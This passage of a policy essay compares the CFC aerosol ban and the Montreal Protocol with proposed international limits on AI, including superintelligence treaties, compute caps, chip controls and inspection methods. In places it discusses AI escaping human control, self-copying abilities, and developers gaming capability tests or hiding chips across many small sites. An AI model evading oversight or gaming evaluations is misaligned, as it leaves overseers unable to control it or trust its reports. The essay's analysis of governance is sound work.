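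Shultz's letter is the best evidence that the ban helped. The United States had acted alone once, so companies had reason to believe it might do so again. But the legal threat, a court deadline of 1987, rested on the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act and EPA's 1980 notice, while the agencies had based the aerosol ban on food and drug law and the Toxic Substances Control Act. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet-level group that Meese chaired, told President Reagan that concern about ozone had led to both the amendments and the ban. The threat could therefore have arisen without the ban.

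### Whether the public stopped worrying

*The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* also quotes the journalist Paul Brodeur, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 1986 that public concern "virtually disappeared" after the ban. He thought most Americans believed the calamity had been averted. Four years after the ban, the chemist Sherwood Rowland showed Brodeur a news report that a CFC company had invested $10 million in a new plant. Rowland took this as a sign that industry no longer expected regulation.

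The idea is plausible because spray cans were the most visible use of CFCs and the easiest to give up. Consumers could switch to pump sprays but had no similar choice when buying refrigerators. Rowlands adds that policymakers took both the fall in CFC use and scientists' lower forecasts of ozone loss as reasons to relax, although the forecasts already allowed for lower emissions. He attributes the fall mainly to the American ban, but European fillers were responsible for more than a quarter of the worldwide drop in aerosol use between 1976 and 1981, and American consumers had caused part of the rest before the ban.

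Complacency after the ban could have delayed a treaty only if public concern would otherwise have lasted longer and led to limits. The first condition is doubtful. EPA proposed its broadest controls in October 1980, two years after the ban began. Then the Reagan administration took office, a recession made regulation look more expensive, and forecasts of ozone loss fell. Reagan ordered agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major new rules, but no study had yet compared the damage from CFCs with the cost of limiting them. Anne Gorsuch, his first EPA administrator, dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare. Any of these could have stopped EPA's plan even if the public had stayed concerned. European consumers had no comparable ban to reassure them, yet they put little pressure on manufacturers.

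On the second condition, Peter Haas, a political scientist whom Rowlands quotes, argues that public sentiment and campaign groups had little effect on the adoption of CFC controls and mostly reinforced rules that governments had already introduced. Haas underrates American consumers in the 1970s and the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawsuit led to the court deadline. But a lawsuit depends more on a few determined lawyers than on public anxiety, and complacency did not prevent this one.

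American officials took the danger of false reassurance seriously. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the State Department and EPA opposed a treaty with only a 20% cut in 1987, arguing that it might be worse than no treaty because it would "convey a false sense of having taken sufficient action". They wanted a deeper cut, so they had a motive to stress this risk. The 50% cut that governments adopted did not have that effect, since the parties replaced it with a complete phase-out within three years. Unlike the 1978 ban, the Protocol required regular reviews of its limits, so governments had to return to the subject whether or not the public was still interested.

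### The aerosol ban as a bargaining position

The criticism that the ban led American diplomats to waste several years has better support. Benedick acknowledged this in the US State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, which he drafted in May 1987. It describes a general aerosol ban as the American position in the "failed negotiations" of 1983–85. Benedick warned that proposing the ban again might revive plans to divide the CFC market among countries, which could cost the United States more than any other country. Even so, one of the three options in his draft was to insist on an aerosol ban before considering any other cut.

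The ban is responsible for the delay only if the United States would otherwise have proposed something better, and it probably would not have. In March 1985, Malone's *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* reported that Under Secretary Allen Wallis doubted the wisdom of pursuing any protocol in view of recent scientific evidence. An administration that hesitated over a limit it already met would hardly have offered to restrict refrigerants. The ban let it propose a limit that required no new cuts at home, which may be why it made a proposal at all. Parson attributes the deadlock to pressure from industry. Whatever the cause, the delay mattered because annual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by about 100,000 tonnes between 1983 and 1986.

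Another objection is that the United States had already made its cheapest cuts before the bargaining began. This made a uniform percentage cut more expensive for American companies, but it is less clear that it made agreement harder. Shultz believed these companies could cut the first 20% with existing products and processes. The Europeans, who were more reluctant, still had cheap cuts available. The federation of European aerosol manufacturers later agreed to reduce its members' CFC use by 90%, according to a note in Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. If the Community had also banned CFC sprays in the 1970s, Britain and France would have found a 50% cut harder to accept in 1987.

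The ban also fed European suspicion. Rowlands quotes a commentator who wrote that in 1986 Europeans still considered the ozone threat "a big hoax", which the Americans were using to capture the market with their alternative chemicals. But the suspicion had begun before the ban, with the dispute over Concorde, and it continued after the negotiators had abandoned the aerosol proposal. The negotiations also had problems largely unrelated to aerosols. In an ADST oral history, the American trade official Robert Reinstein recalls that the 1987 talks became partly a trade negotiation because the British producer ICI did not yet have substitutes for CFCs. He also describes a personal conflict between Benedick and Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the European Commission's senior environment official.

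### Three alternatives to what happened

If the United States had never imposed a federal ban and aerosol use had stayed near its 1977 level of 136,000 tonnes, total American use in 1985 would have been about 346,000 tonnes instead of 218,000, with other uses accounting for about 210,000. A 50% cut would have meant eliminating 173,000 tonnes. Americans could have cut 128,000 tonnes from spray cans, keeping only the 8,000 tonnes in exempt sprays, and the remaining 45,000 tonnes from other uses, reducing those uses by 21%. Under the actual limit, which was half of 218,000 tonnes, keeping the same exempt sprays meant cutting other uses by 109,000 tonnes, or 52%.

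Because the Protocol measured cuts from 1986, the ban made the final American limit stricter. Without the ban, halving CFC use would have been much cheaper for American industry, but the country could then have gone on using 173,000 tonnes a year, against 109,000 under the real limit. The ban's effect on the negotiations is harder to guess. If both sides of the Atlantic had still had large aerosol markets, the two blocs might have agreed sooner on a cut that both could make in spray cans, or they might equally have joined forces to defend those markets.

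In the second alternative, EPA would have followed the ban with the limit on all CFC production that it proposed in 1980. This could have changed the most, because producers could have expected a market for the substitutes they stopped developing around 1981. If DuPont's estimate of five years was right, substitutes might have been ready by the 1986 Leesburg workshop instead of in the early 1990s. American companies would also have had a strong reason to demand the same limit abroad.

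But European factories had enough idle capacity to replace any lost American exports, and to supply American customers unless the limit also covered imports. Companies might have put their effort into getting the limit repealed. In November 1986 the State Department thought unilateral action before an agreement "could undercut the global control effort", but its memorandum, among Benedick's briefing papers, gives no reason. Perhaps industry would have had less to gain from a treaty once the domestic limit it feared was in force. In any case, the election of 1980 made such a limit very unlikely.

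The United States could have offered in 1978 to ban CFC sprays only if the European Community did the same. This would have answered the complaint that it made its cuts without getting anything in return. But the threat to keep allowing CFC sprays would have been weak, because American companies were already abandoning CFC propellants, three states had passed bans, and continued emissions would have harmed Americans as much as anyone. It is also unclear whether federal agencies could have found that the sprays posed an unreasonable risk and then lawfully waited for other governments to act.

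Britain and France could have blocked acceptance in the Council of Ministers with little harm to themselves. By 1987 a refusal looked more harmful, because Congress was considering trade restrictions. At a hearing that May, Senator Chafee asked Benedick whether Chafee's bills had helped the negotiations, and Benedick said they had. A conditional offer without such a penalty might have won a firmer promise at the Munich conference of December 1978, but probably not a ban. Each year of waiting would have added as much as 125,000 tonnes of emissions.

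### Which conditions the agreement needed

Most explanations of the Protocol give the ban a small role. Morrisette's *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* places it in an earlier, domestic stage, and attributes the treaty to better science, public concern and acceptable substitutes. Haas gives most credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who influenced the American government and DuPont, and through them everyone else. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

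The table ranks the main conditions by their probable importance to the 1987 agreement. The order is a judgement, and the first and third places are the most open to dispute.

| Condition | Contribution | Did the 1978 ban cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of stricter American rules | Made a treaty the better option for American companies | Slightly, as a precedent |
| Few producers | Allowed a small number of governments to settle the limits | No |
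| Antarctic ozone hole | Revived concern and discredited the models behind the case for waiting | No |
| Substitutes within reach | Made cuts outside aerosols tolerable | No |
| Threats to restrict trade | Made refusal costly for Europe, and later for non-parties | No |

The threat of American rules ranks first here because officials and companies repeatedly cited it when explaining why they wanted a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe would probably rank the ozone hole higher, since they call it the political trigger. The NASA scientist Robert Watson advised setting the hole aside, but that does not mean that negotiators, or voters at home, could ignore it.

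The small number of producers made agreement feasible, but it cannot explain the timing, because producers were just as few in 1980. In 1986 the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90% of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals under discussion. Trade threats rank last only because they mainly affected later membership.

Even with all of these in place, the United States might have settled for much less. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary about the decision, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and EPA supported, including the automatic second cut of 30%, and overruled several cabinet members. The National Security Archive credits the decision to Shultz's intervention and the economic advisers' finding that the benefits far exceeded the costs. EPA's administrator, Lee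 Thomas, later told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that there was business backing and a market for alternatives.

One treaty is not enough evidence to establish which of these conditions were necessary. The ozone hole, the settlement of the lawsuit and the renewed growth in CFC production all came within about three years of one another, and no comparable chemical went through the same events without an early ban. American producers resisted limits for eight years after the ban, so lost aerosol sales alone cannot have led them to support a treaty. Nor can public complacency have ended regulatory ambition at once, since EPA's boldest plan came after the ban.

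We don't know whether the treaty would have come a year or two earlier without the ban, and the answer may matter less than the dispute suggests. Smith (2010), a former State Department official, argues that success came from the process the Protocol started, not from the agreement itself. If so, the parties' power to tighten the limits after 1987 mattered more than the year they first agreed on them.

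## How far the case carries over to AI

People who want limits on AI cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can restrain a profitable industry before the worst damage occurs. Critics reply that ozone was an unusually easy problem. Both sides have some support in the record, since CFC propellants in spray cans were easy to replace and CFC refrigerants were not. The two cases are most alike in the small number of producers and the role of trade restrictions, and least alike in inspection and military value.

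### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol alongside treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Scher argues that a treaty on AI would not be easy but is not absurd, because governments have done somewhat similar things before.

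Others borrow from the treaty's design. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines the ozone treaties and seven other agreements to work out how a limit on AI might later be loosened. Schwab recommends measurable thresholds and trade penalties for countries that opt out, in an online discussion of what AI policy could learn from climate policy. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) draws similar lessons for rules on cyber threats.

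*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries, and notes that AI develops faster and involves more kinds of actors. It overstates the scientific consensus, because governments signed the Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole.

Some reject the comparison outright. A commenter on Tom Dlal's 2024 post for the treaty's anniversary called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants and simple substitutes. Several scholars quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* give similar reasons for doubting that the Protocol is a model for climate policy. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes that ozone was easy. DuPont's history supports the view that it was not easy for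 refrigeration, where substitutes were still about five years away in 1986.

Many writers on AI prefer other precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest, because they combine legal duties with inspections. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars also draw on civil aviation, financial standards and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

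### Which systems a partial ban could single out

American regulators started with spray cans because people could easily do without them. Proposals to ban superintelligence would instead forbid the most capable systems and leave more limited ones on sale. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. An earlier treaty draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines AGI as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks without being confined to one domain. A narrow system, such as one that only reads medical scans, would fall outside that definition.

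A ban on superintelligence would be easier than an aerosol ban in one respect. Nobody sells superintelligence yet, so no customer would lose a product and no factory would have to convert its production lines.

The boundary is much harder to draw for AI, though. An inspector can tell a hair spray from a refrigerator, but a general AI model has no fixed purpose, since the same model can draft a letter or look for weaknesses in a bank's software. No one knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence either, and Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

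For this reason the draft treaties forbid more than the finished product. *Article I* of one draft bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. Under the version Scher describes, governments would ban large training runs, in which developers build models by having chips process huge amounts of data. They would monitor medium-sized runs, and companies could still use existing models. A ban on one product therefore becomes a limit on how the whole industry works, which is closer to EPA's 1980 plan for all CFC production than to the aerosol rules.

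Finke also mentions the option of banning particular abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help or to carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. This comes closer to banning a use. But Finke notes that nobody has a way to specify capability levels that holds up when a developer tries to get around it.

Someone has to decide which uses are exempt. The FDA could check a claim of essential use by asking whether a pump or a cotton swab would work instead. According to *How to Flip the Script*, later exemptions under the Protocol had time limits and were reviewed by an impartial technical body. An AI treaty could copy both features.

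It would be difficult to decide what the reviewers should test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A company could honestly have presented the first result as proof of safety. Finke also expects governments to disagree with any expert council about which risks matter most, and to resent losing control if its verdict binds them.

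### Growth outside the limit

Growth in other uses of CFCs offset the aerosol cuts worldwide within about a decade. Limits on AI could lose their effect faster. Most proposals would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Finke assumes such a limit and says it would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would let developers keep building better systems with the same compute.

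A simple example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that a system's capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that a treaty cuts the largest permitted training run by 90%. Developers regain the old level once their methods are ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, this takes:

years = ln(10) / ln(g)

The answer is about 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year and 5.7 years if it grows by 50% a year. These growth rates are invented. The CFC calculation gave 13 years for a smaller cut because other uses grew by only 5% a year.

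A treaty could respond by lowering the limit each year. To offset a yearly doubling of efficiency, it would have to halve the limit annually, reaching 1/128 of the original after seven years. At some point the limit would apply to computers owned by universities and small firms, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher argues that if governments banned only large training runs or only this research, progress would continue through the other. The CFC record supports this argument, but a research ban has no counterpart in the ozone treaties, which encouraged research into substitutes. Scher considers verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

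Ozone loss depended on the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so every additional refrigerator mattered a little. If the main danger from AI is instead a single system that escapes human control, a thousand small systems may not add up to one large one, and a limit on the largest training run addresses that danger. Harms that grow with use, such as fraud or job losses, do depend on the total, so a limit on individual training runs would miss most of the problem.

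The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute, with random audits and rising penalties. Firms with better safeguards would pay less. The scheme resembles the permits the EPA considered for CFCs in 1980 and shares their advantage that a company wanting to expand one activity has to give up another or buy someone else's share. But compute permits do not account for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroyed as much ozone in 1990 as in 1974.

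### Substitutes and the interests of leading firms

Political scientist Matthew Paterson, quoted by GESDA, says that "nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray". Narrow AI could replace general-purpose AI just as painlessly where a buyer wants one thing done well. For example, a hospital that needs help with X-rays does not need a system that also writes contracts.

Much of the appeal of general systems, however, is that one product handles many tasks, including ones the buyer did not foresee. Narrow tools would have to handle the same tasks, and someone would have to connect them. If a developer joined enough of them, the result might count as general. Narrow AI is therefore a good substitute for some uses but a poor one for an all-purpose worker, which is what companies are competing hardest to supply.

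A closer counterpart to the new refrigerants would be a general system with much stronger guarantees of safety. Finke discusses proposals for AI that is mathematically proven to meet its safety requirements, and suggests governments might loosen limits once such systems offer a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. But many developers treat the idea as unworkable, whereas in 1980 DuPont at least had a list of candidate molecules and knew how to test them.

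A binding limit could change this by creating a market for proven safety, as limits on CFCs did for their substitutes. Proven safety would probably be expensive, and leading companies could afford it more easily than small rivals. DuPont found the new refrigerants attractive partly because they gave it the same advantage. This is the best argument that AI firms might support a treaty out of self-interest.

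But a common ceiling on capability would be worse for market leaders than the Protocol was for DuPont. The Protocol set each country's limit as a percentage of its 1986 level, so large producers kept large shares. Under a common ceiling, the leader would have to stop there while everyone else could catch up. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the rate this lag implies, a ceiling at the American level would eliminate the lead in about seven months. A leading firm would accept this only if it feared the alternative more, or if it expected to profit from something other than having the best model.

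More money is also at stake in AI. Scher contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock-market value of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. This exaggerates the gap, because a company's value reflects many years of expected profits, while market size usually means yearly sales. Even so, CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is the whole business of a company such as OpenAI.

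OpenAI has nevertheless asked for limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for shared standards among developers. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

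OpenAI's proposal resembles DuPont's statement of September 1986. DuPont supported a limit on all producers while seeing no immediate hazard, and OpenAI wants limits on all developers while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. DuPont made a comparable pledge in the 1970s, but it named nobody to judge the evidence and kept producing CFCs for more than a decade. OpenAI's pledge will mean more if someone outside the company decides when safeguards are sufficient. Downes dismisses the proposal as a way of saying there are no limits.

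OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and improving to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum allowed perplexity.

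The Protocol used a single number to weight each CFC by the ozone it could destroy. That number is a property of the molecule, so a producer could not adjust its gas to look less harmful on a test. A model's perplexity, however, depends on the text that the testers choose, and it does not directly measure whether the model can plan an attack or run a laboratory. A developer could also keep perplexity high on the official text while improving the model in other ways.

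The agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced on 29 September 2026 asks less of the companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether systems work as intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

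Voluntary promises can work. West German aerosol fillers kept theirs, but their promise included a percentage, a date and a quantity that producers already counted. The reported terms of the White House agreement include nothing comparable, so it is closer to the European codes of practice for refrigeration, which called for companies to lose less gas but did not limit how much they used.

Public pressure may also be weaker than it was in the 1970s. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good. But in 1975, American shoppers actually stopped buying CFC sprays, and companies lost sales within months.

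### Chips, remote computing and Article 4

Advanced chips are the part of the AI industry that most resembles CFCs. They are physical goods, few companies can make them, and a country without them has trouble training the largest models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that does not comply with a new international AI agency's safeguards.

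The table sets the main restrictions of Article 4 beside possible AI equivalents.

| Restriction on non-parties in the Protocol | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No exports of CFCs to them | No exports of advanced chips | Some states can make their own |
| No imports of CFCs from them | No purchases of their chips | Hurts only states that export chips |
| No imports of products containing CFCs | No imports of devices or software containing a banned model | Software crosses borders unseen |
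| No imports of products made with CFCs (studied, then dropped) | No imports of goods designed with a banned model | The product carries no trace |
| No technology or subsidies for CFC production | No chip-making machines or technical help | Skilled people can move |

As the last two rows show, a bridge or a drug designed by a forbidden AI would be as hard to identify as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, but chip-making equipment is a stronger point of control than anything in the CFC industry. Scher notes that ASML makes key machines for producing the chips, many of which TSMC manufactures.

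Remote computing has no good counterpart in the ozone case. A company in a country outside the treaty can rent chips in another country's data centre, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model. No chip crosses a border, so a ban on chip exports alone does not stop this. A treaty would have to control what customers do with the chips, much as the EPA required CFC manufacturers to collect signed statements from buyers about how they intended to use the chemicals.

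Renting has one advantage for regulators, though, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a country loses control of a chip once it has exported it. Governments that wanted to draw others into a treaty could allow supervised remote use but refuse to export the chips. The Protocol offered no such halfway arrangement for CFCs, since a seller cannot control a gas after the buyer has it.

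The larger difference is in purpose. Any state could escape the Protocol's trade restrictions by joining. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, American chip controls aim to keep certain chips away from non-allied states. A rival has little reason to change its behaviour if compliance would not restore access. The Secure Chips Agreement would provide a reason, at least on paper, by making access depend on compliance with safeguards.

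Even then, the threat would work best on countries that rely on imports. South Korea depended on foreign markets, but China and India did not and held out for money. A country that can produce its own chips, even inferior ones, is in a similar position to China in 1989. The equivalent of the Multilateral Fund might be supervised access to powerful AI or a share of its profits. Unlike paying for refrigerators, either would give a potential rival more of what the restrictions were supposed to limit.

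MIRI's plan goes much further than trade restrictions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could use sanctions against states developing superintelligence and, if other methods failed, narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities. The treaty needs stronger enforcement than the Protocol because one successful project anywhere would defeat it. The Protocol could tolerate some small non-parties and some smuggling, since the ozone layer would still recover if nearly everyone complied. But a state that fears attack may be less willing to accept the AI treaty.

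### Producers, inspection and military value

One point in the AI supply chain is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories in the world make the core processors for AI chips, so inspectors could in principle track everything that leaves them.

Another participant in the discussion under Dlal's post replied that AI is also easy to control because a handful of companies in one country build the leading models. That is too simple if China is only seven months behind. Still, a few governments settled the ozone limits, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter. Paterson thinks small groups reach agreement more easily, but he also points to the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord, which five governments drafted and others rejected because they had not been invited to take part.

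Like old refrigerators, old chips keep working for years after a limit takes effect, so governments would have to find them. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much power as a home. A data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a sizeable town, which would make it easier to find, and companies usually advertise such projects anyway.

Small sites are harder to find. MIRI's draft would require owners to register anything above the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. A secret programme could in theory spread 50,000 chips over 6,250 sites of that size. Training a large model this way would be slow and awkward because the chips must constantly exchange data, but better methods for training over long distances would make it easier.

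Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to limit the connections between groups of chips, which hampers large training runs more than ordinary use. Another is to have owners record their work so that inspectors can repeat random pieces of it. If inspectors repeat a share s of the pieces and the owner has falsified k of them, the chance of missing every false one is:

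(1 − s)^k

If inspectors check a 1% sample and 300 pieces are false, they would miss all 300 about 5% of the time. This is promising for chips the owner has declared, but it doesn't help find hidden ones. Scher describes the whole field as early-stage research.

The Montreal Protocol required much less oversight than an AI agreement would. Yearly totals of production and trade were enough to check compliance, and small errors hardly mattered. Nobody had to inspect the chemicals inside refrigerators or restrict chemists' research.

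Military value is probably the hardest difference to overcome. CFCs had some military uses, which EPA exempted, but no country's security depended on making more of them than its rivals did. Altman and Brockman themselves say that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, February 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke in favour of rejecting global governance and pursuing "real AI sovereignty". But official positions can change quickly, as the State Department's did on CFCs between 1985 and 1986.

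Scher answers the military objection by arguing that a superintelligence nobody can control would also destroy the country that built it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over others. If governments believed this, their incentives would be better than they were for ozone, where each country suffered only a small part of the damage from its own emissions.

The argument depends on how likely loss of control seems. Suppose that a government expects a gain G from a superintelligence that stays under control, a loss L from one that does not, and a probability p of losing control. Building it looks worthwhile if:

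p < G / (G + L)

If the loss from a disaster would be nine times the gain from success, building is worthwhile only when the risk of disaster is below 10%. A government that estimates the risk at 5% would build, and one that estimates it at 20% would not. But the second government may build anyway if it expects the first to, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the disaster. Agreement on the size of the risk therefore matters more than it did in 1987, when governments that disagreed about the forecasts could compromise on a percentage cut in CFCs. Scher accepts that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or biological weapons.

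### Speed and the order of steps

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but that institutions could still set safeguards and standards. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that "loss of control is a very real risk" and reports that he does not believe in halting AI. His examples were the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change, but the Vienna Convention is the same kind of agreement.

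Norway and Finland, which helped write the first draft of the ozone convention, hosted an online meeting of leaders on AI safety. Singapore's prime minister proposed there a trial system for sharing lessons from serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). UNEP's experience suggests that some of the leading AI countries might not report, since several of the largest CFC-producing countries at first sent it no figures.

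Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for the Vienna sequence, in which governments first agreed to cooperate and only later agreed on limits. He would reverse the order. Countries would immediately accept a cap on training compute, and a new organisation would then have five years to propose the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

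Finke bases this partly on a contrast between the exponential growth of AI and the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone. That is fair for ozone but less so for the industry, since CFC production was doubling about every six years until 1974. He also attributes the lack of limits in the Vienna Convention to scientific uncertainty, but the deadlock over which limits to adopt also contributed.

The timing still supports him. Seven years passed between the first session on an ozone convention and the Protocol's entry into force, twelve times the gap Finke cites between American and Chinese models. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard for AI to need revision within a year or two, whereas the Protocol required a review only every four years. But negotiators spent most of those seven years arguing over aerosols and capacity. Once they turned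 to total emissions at Leesburg, they needed only a year to produce a treaty.

Putting limits first makes it harder to persuade countries to join. Britain and France could sign the Vienna Convention because it placed no burden on them, and the forum it created was available when their positions changed. Under Finke's plan, a doubtful government would face the full burden on the first day. He tries to compensate by letting members leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten them. He chose that period because a company has built a leading AI data centre in about four months. Members of the Vienna Convention must wait four years before they can begin to withdraw, and none has withdrawn.
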